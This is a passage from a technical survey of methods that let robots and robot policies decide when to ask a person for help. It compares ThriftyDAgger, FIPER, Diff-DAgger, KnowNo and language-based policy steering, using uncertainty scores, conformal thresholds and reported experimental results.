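In the five years since these results, researchers have found several weaknesses in the design, including its budget. ThriftyDAgger recalculates its thresholds after every episode, so there is always a riskiest 1% of states, even for a robot that has mastered the task. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, found that recalculating their own threshold in this way largely stopped requests from becoming rarer during training.

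CRSAIL returns to nearest-neighbour distance, measuring how far a state is from the fifth-nearest demonstration. It sets the threshold once, after the robot has learned from its first demonstrations. The threshold is so strict that the robot would ask in 93–95% of the states it visits at that stage. As the robot collects more labels, fewer states exceed the threshold. On a simulated pushing task, CRSAIL needed 28% as many labels as DAgger, while ThriftyDAgger needed 65%. In balancing a double pendulum, CRSAIL needed 3% and ThriftyDAgger 10%.

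CRSAIL did worse than ThriftyDAgger on a one-legged hopping robot (37% against 28%). Firouzkouhi and colleagues explain that the expert in that task usually fell over after a few hops, so its demonstrations included many failing states. A separate risk estimate should detect such states, which are dangerous but familiar. CRSAIL also collects its labels after each episode ends, too late to help the robot recover during that episode, though they can improve its next attempt.

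Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, replaced novelty with a learned prediction of when the teacher would step in. Their network learns to output −1 for the teacher's own actions and +1 for robot actions that differ too much from them. Training also passes these values back to earlier states, so the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. In one driving example, the teacher intervened when the car in front turned suddenly, but the ensemble's variance did not predict the intervention.

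With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, Cai and colleagues' simulated car completed 82% of its test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger. The expert completed 84%. The expert was a trained network, and the study had no human participants. Cai and colleagues report that the robot asks less as it improves, although they also recalculate their threshold as a quantile. Part of the reduction may come from shorter takeovers, because control returns to the robot as soon as its action matches the expert's.

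### Asking at the right moment

The value of a takeover for training also depends on when it starts. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated arm to open a drawer and handle an object as part of a sequence of steps, then changed the object's pose so that the old grasp no longer worked. They started the expert's takeover at six different times and trained on the same number of expert actions each time. The robot later succeeded in 42% of attempts when the expert took over immediately, compared with 78% when the expert took over at step 80. An early takeover fills much of the training data with movements the robot can already perform.

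Their system adjusts its threshold based on what the expert does first. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, so the system lowers the threshold. It raises the threshold if the expert does what the robot would have done anyway, since the request came too early. Judged by success after training, the system was the best of four approaches in 13 of 15 simulated settings. It also did best at plugging in a real cable, but those results come from selected runs of 30 consecutive trials.

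A request for help timed to be most useful for learning may come too late for safety. In the simulations, Zhao and colleagues assumed that their programmed expert could complete the task from any state in which it took over. If a late request can leave a person with a dropped glass or a damaged connector, the robot should ask earlier, even if this makes some of the training data redundant.

### Better evidence of trouble

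Newer methods also use evidence that ThriftyDAgger did not. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compares both the camera images and the robot's planned movement with successful examples. The robot asks for help when, for two checks in a row, the scene looks unfamiliar or its plan differs from what worked in similar scenes. The second comparison resembles Plaut and colleagues' rule of measuring distance only to states where the mentor chose the same action, since both test whether past examples support taking this action in the current state. As in ThriftyDAgger, the thresholds for handing control back to the robot are separate and stricter.

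They tested the system on real two-armed robots that folded towels, sorted objects and packed boxes. Across seven tasks, average success without help rose from 31% to 80% after two rounds of takeovers. Letting the operator decide when to take over and hand back raised success to 69% and took more of the operator's time (180 seconds per task, compared with 123). Adding ten full demonstrations per task raised it only to 56%.

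In a separate test, Tang and Zhi moved a box by 5 cm so that the robot would fail to grasp its lid. Their system asked for help in time in every one of these runs, and never asked needlessly in ten ordinary runs. Their adaptation of LazyDAgger caught 40% of the failures and raised false alarms in eight of the ten ordinary runs. Without its image comparison, Tang and Zhi's system caught none of the failures, because the robot was planning a normal grasp in the wrong place.

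*Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) describes an insertion robot that calls for a person when the measured contact force differs from the force it predicted. A jammed peg causes this difference even if the camera image looks normal. Nobody has to watch continuously, so one expert can supervise several robots.

Other methods decide when to ask by monitoring how the policy generates its action. In *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the policy starts from a random movement and improves it in small steps, guided by a learned score. Training sets how quickly the score should rise along the way. If the score keeps departing from that pattern over several decisions, the robot calls an expert, whose recovery becomes new training data. *EqC* needs no ensemble or separate risk network.

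The helper can also be another model. In *WISER-RL* (2026), the robot samples several possible actions and measures how much they disagree. When the smoothed disagreement first crosses a threshold, a GPT model takes over for the rest of the attempt, and the robot learns from the result. Because this doesn't interrupt a supervisor, the designer can allow many more requests. But it makes the robot safer only if the GPT model can choose suitable actions in the states where the robot needs help.

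## Robot arms with FIPER: requiring two warnings instead of one

ThriftyDAgger's robot asks for help if a state is either novel or risky, and it needs records of failed attempts to estimate the risk. FIPER, a monitor for robot arms introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), uses only successful runs. It raises an alarm only when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and the movements its policy generates are also widely scattered. FIPER predicts whether a run will fail, which is not quite the same as deciding whether to ask a person.

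FIPER works with generative policies, which can produce many different movements for the same camera image. Such a policy starts from random numbers and refines them in small steps into an action chunk, a short sequence of actions. In one test task, a chunk has 16 actions, and the robot carries out eight before it plans again. Running the policy several times on the same image, with different random numbers each time, gives a sample of the movements the robot might make.

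### Measuring familiarity with a random network

FIPER's first score comes from random network distillation, a novelty detector that researchers originally developed to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning:

1. Create a network with random weights and never train it. This is the target.
2. Train a second, slightly larger network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's outputs on observations from successful runs.
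3. While the robot works, give the current observation to both networks and measure the distance between their outputs.

The target's outputs are arbitrary. The predictor learns to match them only on the kind of input it was trained on, so the gap between their outputs is usually larger on unfamiliar input.

Both networks receive the features that the policy's own image encoder extracts. Römer and colleagues found that this worked much better than using raw images, where irrelevant visual changes also look new. Using these features also let them train the detector on only 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. But feature collapse can still hide a change, because the gap stays small if the encoder discards the detail that changed.

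"Familiar" here means similar to what the robot observed when it succeeded, not to the teacher's demonstrations. A state that the teacher demonstrated often may therefore count as unfamiliar if the robot always fails from it.

### Two clear routes or no clear route

The second score measures how scattered the sampled movements are. Variance is a misleading measure of this when a robot has several good options. Suppose a gripper has to pass a post, and the policy generates eight chunks. The table shows how far to the side of the post each chunk would put the gripper as it passes it.

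| Situation | Eight sampled positions (cm) | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route | 10 every time | 0 | 0 bits |
| Two routes | −10 four times, 10 four times | 100 | 1 bit |
| No clear route | −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 21 | 3 bits |

To calculate the entropy, we divide the line into cells 2 cm wide, find the share p of samples in each cell, and add up −p log₂ p. Two cells with half the samples each give 1 bit, and eight cells with an eighth each give 3 bits. The variance is nearly five times as high for the policy with two good routes as for the one that might steer straight into the post. Entropy ranks the two policies correctly because it doesn't depend on how far apart the occupied cells are.

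Römer and colleagues call their version action-chunk entropy. They sample between 30 and 256 chunks. They then do this calculation for the gripper's predicted position at each step of the chunk and add up the results.

A choice between distinct, workable options still raises the entropy. One task in the FIPER paper allows six arrangements of blocks, and six equally likely options give 2.6 bits, close to the 3 bits for eight scattered samples. A threshold high enough to allow for all six could fail to flag a robot with no workable plan. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that varied demonstrations can raise the threshold and hide failures.

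### Diff-DAgger's case against ensembles

*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) makes a similar argument against ensembles. In its example, a robot can reach its goal by going either way round a circle. Where the paths divide, one model in the ensemble may choose clockwise and another anticlockwise. If uncertainty is measured by the variance between the models, this disagreement counts as uncertainty even though either choice would succeed.

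Their alternative works with diffusion policies, which learn to generate movements from noise by training to remove noise added to demonstrated movements. The policy generates a movement, the system adds fresh noise to it, and the policy tries to remove that noise. It should do this well for both routes round the circle, because both were in its training data, and badly in states unlike that data. The robot asks for help if the error in removing the noise stays above a high percentile of the errors on the training data, usually the 99th, for one or two steps in a row.

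Lee and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped object into position. The demonstrations came either from one programmed teacher or from two that turned the object in opposite directions. For each method, they ran the robot 100 times without help and checked whether it would have asked for help in the runs that failed.

| Method | One teacher: failures flagged | One teacher: successes without a request | Two teachers: failures flagged | Two teachers: successes without a request |
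|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five policies | 100% | 11% | 29% | 90% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 100% | 2% | 58% | 66% |
| Diff-DAgger | 83% | 92% | 100% | 52% |

With two teachers, the ensemble requested help too rarely and missed most of the failures, whereas the argument would lead us to expect too many requests. According to Lee and colleagues, the opposing demonstrations made the models' predictions differ on the training data as well, which raised the threshold so that unfamiliar states no longer stood out. Equivalent actions can therefore cause needless requests for help or missed failures, depending on how the designer sets the threshold.

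The choice of method also affected how well the robot learned. After training on camera images with the same number of demonstrations from two teachers, the robot succeeded in 79% of attempts with Diff-DAgger, 68% with ThriftyDAgger and 59% with the ensemble. With ordinary imitation, in which it never asked for help, it succeeded in 71%.

### What the false-alarm guarantee covers

FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent planning steps, so that one odd camera image doesn't trigger an alarm. If the window is five steps and the threshold is 15, one score of 9 and four scores of 1 add up to 13, which is too low for a warning, while five scores of 4 add up to 20 and produce one. When Römer and colleagues used only the latest step, the monitor flagged most of the successful runs.

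FIPER sets its thresholds from successful runs by conformal prediction, applied to whole runs instead of single examples. The simplest version takes the highest score from each run and sorts these maxima. With 50 runs and a false-alarm limit of 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest maximum. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 10% chance of ever exceeding it. With only ten runs, this method cannot guarantee any limit below one in 11, or about 9%, because a new successful run may have that much chance of exceeding even the highest of the ten maxima.

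A second version, the conformal band, uses a threshold that changes during the run. At each step, the threshold is the average score plus a margin wide enough to keep the desired share of successful runs below it throughout. Requiring both warnings preserves the guarantee, because they can't occur together more often than either one occurs. If either warning were enough, two 10% limits on false alarms would only guarantee a combined limit of 20%.

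The guarantee does not limit missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Limiting missed failures would require examples of failure, which Römer and colleagues avoid collecting because doing so can endanger a robot and its surroundings. The guarantee also does not cover successes in unfamiliar conditions, such as with blocks of a new size. In tests that included such conditions, the conformal band flagged 16% of successful runs, although the limits on these false alarms ranged from 1% to 10%.

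FIPER's best-known result uses a third kind of threshold, which has no guarantee. It is calculated separately for each step, so a successful run has a new chance of a false alarm at every step. If that chance were 5% and the steps were independent, 92% of successful 50-step runs would trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The real figure is lower because neighbouring windows share most of their scores.

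### Five tasks and two rules

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, and changed the conditions to cause more failures:

- **Sorting:** an arm pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colours. The researchers changed the sizes of the blocks and the positions of the boxes.
- **Stacking:** an arm places a block on a target area. They changed the block sizes and moved the target.
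- **Pushing a T:** a T-shaped object has to end up in a marked position. Its shape and size varied.
- **Pretzel:** a real arm folds a rope into a pretzel. They moved the rope or twisted it about its own axis, which makes it spring back after the robot puts it down.
- **Chair:** a real mobile robot pushes a chair under a table from different starting positions.

The twisted rope shows why a monitor has to keep running. The first camera images look normal, and the problem appears only after the robot has laid down one end.

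In the table, a rule "clears" a successful run if it raises no alarm. The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm as a share of the maximum run length.

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes cleared | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both warnings | Separate for each step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both warnings | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both warnings | Conformal, constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
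| Either warning | Separate for each step | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| Either warning | Conformal band | 98% | 18% | 8% |
| Either warning | Conformal, constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Unfamiliarity only | Conformal, constant | 89% | 45% | 18% |
| Entropy only | Separate for each step | 92% | 56% | 25% |

With the per-step threshold, accepting either warning is useless because it flags almost every run. That threshold suits the "both" rule, since a warning that goes off too easily causes no false alarm unless the other goes off too. With the stricter constant threshold, the "either" rule catches 93% of failures and clears 43% of successes. It is still less accurate than requiring both, but the gap is much smaller than you would expect from comparing 65% with 5%. Römer and colleagues recommend the constant threshold for the "either" rule, and suggest using that rule where a failure could hurt someone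 or damage something expensive.

Most of the improvement over entropy alone came from one task. Requiring unfamiliarity as well raised the average share of successes cleared from 56% to 65%, but the gain was only one to three percentage points in each simulated task. The chair task accounted for about three-quarters of the average gain, with its share rising from 60% to 93%. It had 20 test runs, about 13 of them successes, so the difference amounts to roughly four runs. The averages weight each task equally, although the three simulated tasks supplied 1,500 of the 1,540 test runs. In those three tasks, FIPER caught 86% of failures and cleared 54% of successes.

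Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on these tasks, so performance on a new task could be worse. One of FIPER's two windows was 50 steps long. No run in the T or chair tasks lasted that long, so that window's "recent" scores in those tasks included everything since the start of the run.

Most alarms would be false for a robot that seldom fails. If it failed in ten runs out of 100, the rule that catches 91% of failures and raises no alarm in 65% of successful runs would catch nine failures and raise about 32 false alarms. With the conformal band, the rule would catch seven and raise about 14 false alarms.

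### A confident robot in a new state

Confident Execution asks for help if either of its tests fails. FIPER uses similar evidence but requires both warnings, because policies often succeed in unfamiliar conditions and often vary their movements in familiar ones. Requiring both makes sense for predicting failure, but a robot that used this rule to decide when to ask would not ask in an unfamiliar state where its policy was confident, which is the case Chernova and Veloso added their distance test to catch.

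Suppose a robot has learned to pick up tennis balls, and someone puts an egg on the table. The unfamiliarity score is 9, above its threshold of 4. The policy generates 32 chunks, and in 31 of them the gripper moves to the same cell, so the entropy is only 0.2 bits, below its threshold of 1.5. The "both" rule lets the robot carry on, and it squeezes the egg as hard as it would a tennis ball. The "either" rule would make it ask for help. The highway car with the nearest vehicle 20 metres behind was also in a state that was unfamiliar but not ambiguous.

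If the object were an orange, the scores might be the same and the usual grip would probably work. FIPER would then be right to stay quiet, and a request would waste somebody's time. Whether to ask depends on quantities that neither score measures:

value of asking = (person's chance of success − robot's chance of success) × cost of failure − cost of interrupting

Suppose a failure is ten times as bad as an interruption, and a person succeeds 95% of the time. If the robot would succeed with 30% of eggs and 93% of oranges, the net benefit of asking, measured in interruptions, is 0.65 × 10 − 1 = 5.5 for an egg and 0.02 × 10 − 1 = −0.8 for an orange. Under the "either" rule, the robot asks about both. This is still better than never asking if more than about one in eight of the unfamiliar objects are eggs, even without counting what the robot learns from the answers.

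A correct alarm can come too late to help, as with the fallen pole in cart-pole. In the sorting task, Römer and colleagues end the run if a block falls off the table and misses its box, because the block is then lost for good. An alarm just before the end would still count as a correct prediction.

### INSIGHT: learning when to ask from labels

The "both" and "either" rules combine the evidence in a fixed way, but a designer with examples of failure can train a network to combine it. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) does this for π0-FAST, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. π0-FAST produces movements as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces words, and each token comes from a probability distribution.

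INSIGHT records four numbers for every token: the entropy of the distribution, the negative log-probability of the chosen token, and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A small network reads the whole series and outputs the probability that the robot needs help at that step. For training, an expert marked every step in which the robot's action did not contribute to the task. In a version that took less work to label, the only label was whether the whole run succeeded.

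On 160 runs in familiar conditions, the network trained on step labels caught 78% of the steps that needed help, and 80% of its requests were justified. Karli and colleagues compared it with a single threshold on entropy, which they set by conformal prediction to miss at most 20% of those steps. This guarantee is the opposite of FIPER's, and they could make it only because they had labelled examples of trouble. The threshold caught 82% of the steps, which met the target, but only about a third of its requests were justified.

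Neither method worked well when the researchers moved the objects or introduced new ones. The entropy threshold caught 75% of the steps that needed help, which was below its target because the guarantee no longer applied. The network caught only 43%. It can learn from its labels which patterns of uncertainty precede trouble, but its inputs don't include the camera image or the object. If the model produces an unsuitable movement with the usual probabilities, the four numbers the network receives may contain no sign of it.

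The labels also affected how readily the robot asked for help. With step labels, it first asked at step 5.6 on average in failed runs, and asked 0.7 times per successful run. With whole-run labels, it first asked at step 7.9 on average in failed runs, but asked only 0.1 times per successful run. The expert's labels identify unproductive actions, not the moments when a person could do better, so even reproducing them perfectly would not fully settle when the robot should ask.

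### Results from 2026

Members of FIPER's group have since returned to ensembles with a measure designed to avoid the problem of multiple routes. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, study policies that turn random numbers into a movement by following a learned velocity, the direction and speed of change at each stage. They train two copies of a policy on the same data in different orders. They then follow one copy's path from random numbers to movement and compare both copies' velocities at the same points along it. If both have learned to pass a post on either side, their velocities should be similar everywhere, even if their final movements differ.

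This measure had a balanced accuracy of 72% across the T task, simulated household tasks and three real tasks with new objects in the background. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes cleared. The best alternative scored 64%, and action-chunk entropy scored 61%. The new measure cleared 81% of successes, compared with 54% for random network distillation, which supports the authors' view that unfamiliar observations alone are an unreliable sign of failure. They tested FIPER's two scores only separately, so the results don't show how well the "both" rule would have done. On the real robot, the second copy added 89 milliseconds to each planning step.

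Other recent monitors combine similar components differently. *FailureSpot* (2026) also uses a conformal band from successful runs, but applies it to a learned failure score. *VLA-Scope* (2026) feeds features of the robot's actions and a category of unfamiliarity into a logistic regression, which adds up the evidence. A very strong sign of one kind can make up for a weak sign of the other, whereas FIPER's rule would not raise an alarm.

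Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, come closest to measuring whether help is worth having. They compared a robot policy with a stronger "supervisor" policy, a stand-in for a person, from the same starting positions, and examined which uncertainty scores identified the starts where handing over improved the result. Their own score measures how well the training examples cover the current observation in the policy's feature space. It is similar to nearest-neighbour distance but takes all nearby examples into account.

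On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect hindsight scores 1, two versions of this score reached 0.50 and 0.51. The velocity-based ensemble reached 0.48 and action-chunk entropy 0.29. But counting the demonstrations of each task reached 0.52, so this test mostly measured how well a method recognised tasks with little training data. Keller and colleagues therefore also changed the inputs within each task and trained the supervisor to handle these changes.

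| Change | Robot's success | Supervisor's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 79% |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 0% | 50% |
| Instruction strongly paraphrased | 13% | 58% |
| Object names replaced by synonyms | 27% | 68% |

Mild image noise was detectable but harmless, so asking for help would have gained nothing. Moving the main camera hurt both policies about equally. When something hid most of the target object, the supervisor did nine percentage points worse than the robot, so handing over made failure more likely. All the handovers took place before the robot started moving, so these results don't show how well a person could rescue a run that was already going wrong.

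Keller and colleagues also calculated a separate unfamiliarity score for each input. Blacking out the wrist camera raised that camera's score, and paraphrasing the instruction raised the instruction's score. The separate scores did not detect a mismatch when the instruction came from another task and that task's objects were absent from the scene, because the instruction and the image were each familiar on their own. A score for the policy's combined features detected this mismatch almost every time. The separate scores could help determine what to request, such as a camera check or a reworded instruction, but Keller and colleagues have not yet tested this use.

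## Cups and blocks: clarifying an instruction or taking over the arm

FIPER can warn that a run is likely to fail, but it doesn't identify the kind of help needed. That depends on what the robot is uncertain about. A person can clarify which bowl they want with one word, but somebody has to take over the arm if the robot can't pick the bowl up. Two systems for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language choose between acting and asking by counting how many options remain plausible. KnowNo can only ask questions in words, while uncertainty-aware policy steering can also request a takeover.

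### Which bowl?

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built KnowNo around a large language model that plans a robot's next step. In their main example, a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model receives the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
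2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the program records the probability it gives to each letter.
3. Every option whose probability reaches a threshold goes into the prediction set.
4. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

For the two bowls, the model gave a score of 0.44 to putting the plastic bowl in the microwave and 0.41 to putting the metal one there. Recycling the plastic bowl got 0.08, and throwing away the metal one got 0.03. Only the first two options were above the threshold of 0.21, so the robot asked whether the person meant the plastic bowl or the metal one.

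In another example, an apple and a dirty sponge are on the counter, and the person asks the robot to dispose of "it" because it is rotten. The model gave a confidence of 0.56 to composting the apple and 0.20 to throwing away the sponge. Only composting the apple meets the same threshold, so the robot acts without asking. If the robot had needed a confidence of 0.9 to act, it would have asked in both examples.

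To limit failures to 15%, KnowNo uses conformal prediction to set the threshold from 400 calibration scenarios with known answers. A different 400 scenarios would give a slightly different threshold, so Ren and colleagues aimed for a lower failure rate, which works out at about 11%, to be 99% sure that their threshold was strict enough.

If the right option is in the set, the robot either carries it out or offers it to the person, who picks it, so the plan can fail only when the right option is missing. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although the robot then asks more often. In a test without the physical robot, GPT-3.5 tended to pick the letters D and E whatever the options were. Its plans were still correct 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the main model, PaLM-2L.

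In the kitchen experiments with a real robot, Ren and colleagues set a target of 85%, and the robot's plans were right 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it never asked. But it completed only 76% of the tasks, because the arm successfully carried out only about 86% of the correct plans. KnowNo assumes that the arm can do whatever the plan requires, so it never asks for help with the movement.

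The robot also doesn't ask about every ambiguous instruction. When a person asked it to put "the soda" in "the drawer", there were two sodas and two drawers, but the prediction set contained only the Coke and the top drawer. The person happened to want that, so the run counted as a success. Lucky guesses like this are consistent with the guarantee, which limits how often the robot gets the plan wrong.

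Detecting ambiguity is harder when instructions are more varied. *AmbiK* (2025) pairs 1,000 ambiguous kitchen tasks with clear versions of the same tasks. Three methods based on conformal prediction and two simpler ones generally performed poorly on it, whichever language model they used.

### Adding "none of the above"

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses a prediction set that accounts for what the arm can do. The options in the set are the predicted results of movements the policy has generated, so an option appears only if the policy has some way to attempt it.

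1. The policy generates ten possible movements from the current camera images.
2. A world model, which is a network that predicts future images, estimates how each movement would turn out. The policy plans only a short way ahead, so it plans each further stretch from the last predicted image.
3. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, describes each outcome in a sentence. The program merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds "none of the above".
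4. Another vision-language model estimates how likely each option is to be what the person asked for. The options above the threshold form the prediction set.

If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer and checks the options again. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the arm.

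Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to put a block in a hole. The table gives their probabilities for three requests. With a threshold of, say, 0.3, each request leads to a different response.

| Requested hole | Fails to insert | Back left | Back right | None of the above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back left corner | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Carry out the movement |
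| "My dominant-hand side" | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.15 | Ask "left or right?" |
| Front left | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 | Request a takeover |

Vision-language models tend to be overconfident when they judge the options directly. The system therefore has the model first list what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then estimate how well each option fits each meaning. Suppose all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole, and the person asks for the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If the model assigns equal probability to left and right, and 90% to the correct option for each meaning, the right-hand hole gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. "None of the above" also gets 0.5, because no movement would suit a left-handed person. Both options stay in the set, so the robot asks the person which side they mean. If the answer is "left", only "none of the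 above" should remain at the next check, and the robot asks the person to take over.

A question in words is less useful when the person's meaning is already clear. If the person has asked for the left-hand hole but the model's output leaves it uncertain whether the predicted movement will get the block in, the set may contain "left hole" and "none of the above". Under the rule, any set with more than one option counts as a problem with the instruction, so the robot asks what the person wants, even though repeating "left" would not settle whether the arm can get the block in.

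A takeover also provides training data. While the person steers, the system records how their actions differ from the policy's, then trains a small extra network, called a residual policy, to make similar corrections. Afterwards, this network can adjust only half of the ten movements, so that the robot keeps the skills it already had.

### The cost of asking

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on two tasks with a real arm and one in simulation. The real arm placed a cup in one of two bins, marked "clean" and "dirty", and inserted a block into one of two holes. The simulated task was to put a nut on a peg with its handle facing left or right. For each task, they calibrated the threshold on 80 pairs of a starting scene and an instruction, half of them clear and half ambiguous, and tested on another 40 pairs with the same split. They set a target of 85%.

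The system was compared with HG-DAgger, in which a person decides when to take over, and EnsembleDAgger, which asks for help when several policies disagree. The intervention rate is the share of a run's time steps that needed human input, averaged over the 40 test runs.

| Task | Policy steering | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
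| Nut (simulated) | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

In these figures, a spoken question counts as one time step. If a run lasts 100 steps and the robot asks one question in half of the runs, each additional step counted per question adds 0.005 to the average. Policy steering would lose its lead over HG-DAgger in the block task if a question counted as three steps, and in the cup task if it counted as nine. It would lose its lead over EnsembleDAgger only if a question counted as more than 40 steps in the block task and more than 20 in the cup task. However, the rate leaves out the effort of watching the robot, which HG-DAgger requires throughout every run.

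The next table gives the results for the cup before and after training on the takeovers. Each row covers 20 runs.

| Instruction | Acted and succeeded | Rightly asked for help instead of acting | Acted and failed | Asked for help needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, before training | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ambiguous, before training | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Clear, after training | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
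| Ambiguous, after training | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Before the extra training, the robot made the right decision in 36 of 40 runs. Afterwards, it succeeded in 34 runs instead of 30 and no longer requested help, but it also acted and failed in six runs instead of three. These numbers are too small to establish that training made the robot overconfident, but they show that a higher success rate doesn't always mean fewer confident mistakes.

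The questions themselves made a modest difference. An uncalibrated version that always picks the most likely option and never asks a question succeeded in 16 of 20 runs with clear instructions and 10 of 20 with ambiguous ones. Before the extra training, the calibrated system succeeded in 17 and 13. With the block, the calibrated system also had one more success on clear instructions and three more on ambiguous ones.

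The comparison with policies trained by the two DAgger methods is less informative. After training, HG-DAgger's policy put the cup in the right bin in 10 and 11 of 20 runs. The underlying policy receives camera images but not the instruction, and HG-DAgger has no separate model to select a movement that fits the instruction, so even if the arm moved flawlessly, it would go to the wrong bin about half the time.

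For the block, policy steering reached 75% with clear instructions and 70% with ambiguous ones, both below the 85% target. The paper attributes this to contact between objects being hard to predict. Its proof covers whether the prediction set contains the right options, and assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are accurate.

### Ambiguous instructions and conflicting labels

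An ambiguous instruction differs from an ambiguous state, in which the training labels disagree. The cup policy learned from 100 demonstrations that covered both bins, so similar images came with different actions. A test based only on the images and the demonstrated actions would find a conflict even when the person's instruction was clear. But once the person says "left bin", the policy has no need to ask, because the instruction supplies the feature that the image lacks. Similarly, the distance to the car alongside would resolve some of the highway car's conflicts.

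Demonstrations can also agree even when an instruction is ambiguous. Suppose every demonstration in an office kitchen put the Coke in the top drawer. A new colleague who asks for it to go in "the drawer" could still mean the middle one, but a policy that relied on agreement among its demonstrations would act without asking.

An instruction can also leave the choice open on purpose. KnowNo needs only one acceptable option in its set, so if someone asks for a cola and either Coke or Pepsi will do, the robot can bring one. Yuan and colleagues want every suitable option in the set so that the robot doesn't guess at an unstated preference, but this means the robot may ask when the person has no preference. Their ambiguous instructions include moving the cup into "any bin" and putting the block in "an open hole". Taken literally, these allow either choice, as with the post that a robot can pass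 on either side, but they count a question as the correct response in their experiment.

A policy can also be incapable in a familiar state. In 10 of the 40 calibration cases with clear instructions on the real robot, Yuan and colleagues found that none of the ten movements placed the object as requested, although the demonstrations had covered both destinations. If every movement had a one-in-three chance of success, roughly the original policy's success rate, all ten would fail less than 2% of the time. The policy must therefore have been much worse from some starting positions than from others, or strongly biased towards the wrong destination. A nearest-neighbour test could classify all these scenes as familiar. A policy can also succeed in an unfamiliar scene, as when a robot trained on tennis balls picks up an orange.

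### Choosing the kind of help

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) argues that a single confidence score can hide these differences, and that a robot should track what it is uncertain about. The robot may need to ask a question when intent is unclear, observe again when an effect is uncertain, or use a different skill when a plan is infeasible. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) adds vagueness, where an instruction has no clear boundary, and points out that KnowNo doesn't address it. The table combines these distinctions with cases from earlier sections.

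| What causes the uncertainty | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction fits several things | "Pick up the apple", with several apples on the table | A question in words |
| The instruction is vague | "Clean this table thoroughly" | Asking how clean is clean enough |
| The robot can't see something | A toy car that may be under the table | Moving to get a better view |
| The policy can't do the task | No movement gets the cup into the requested bin | A takeover or a different skill |
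| The state is unfamiliar | The nearest car is 20 metres behind | The teacher's action for that state |
| Several actions are equally good | A post in an empty room | Choosing either side |

Only some of these situations require a person's help, and only some of the answers are useful as training data. Which apple someone wants today may not be the one they want tomorrow, whereas a person who takes over the arm can demonstrate a movement it will need again.

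The causes can't always be separated. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* notes that if a robot misidentifies an object, the mistake can affect its understanding of the task, the input to its skill and its record of the scene at once. The instruction, the plan and the predicted result may then agree with each other and all be wrong.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar states

The 85% target applies only if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. The threshold is based on how much probability the model gave to right answers in those cases, and the model might give right answers much less probability in a different kind of case. Suppose Ren and colleagues' kitchen robot encounters a plastic bowl with a metal rim, unlike anything in the calibration scenarios. If the scene description says only "plastic bowl", the model might give 0.9 to putting it in the microwave.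 The prediction set would then contain only that option, and the robot would start the microwave without asking.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) states the general result that no method can guarantee its target for arbitrary new cases, but the shortfall is at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any one event. If 10% of new cases are of a kind that never occurred in calibration, and the rest are unchanged, the distance is 0.1 and the guarantee falls from 85% to 75%. If every new case is of an unknown kind, the distance is 1 and there is no guarantee.

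In practice, nobody knows this distance in advance. For gradual changes, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) suggests giving recent calibration cases more weight than old ones. The weighting doesn't help with the first example of something new, because no earlier case resembles it.

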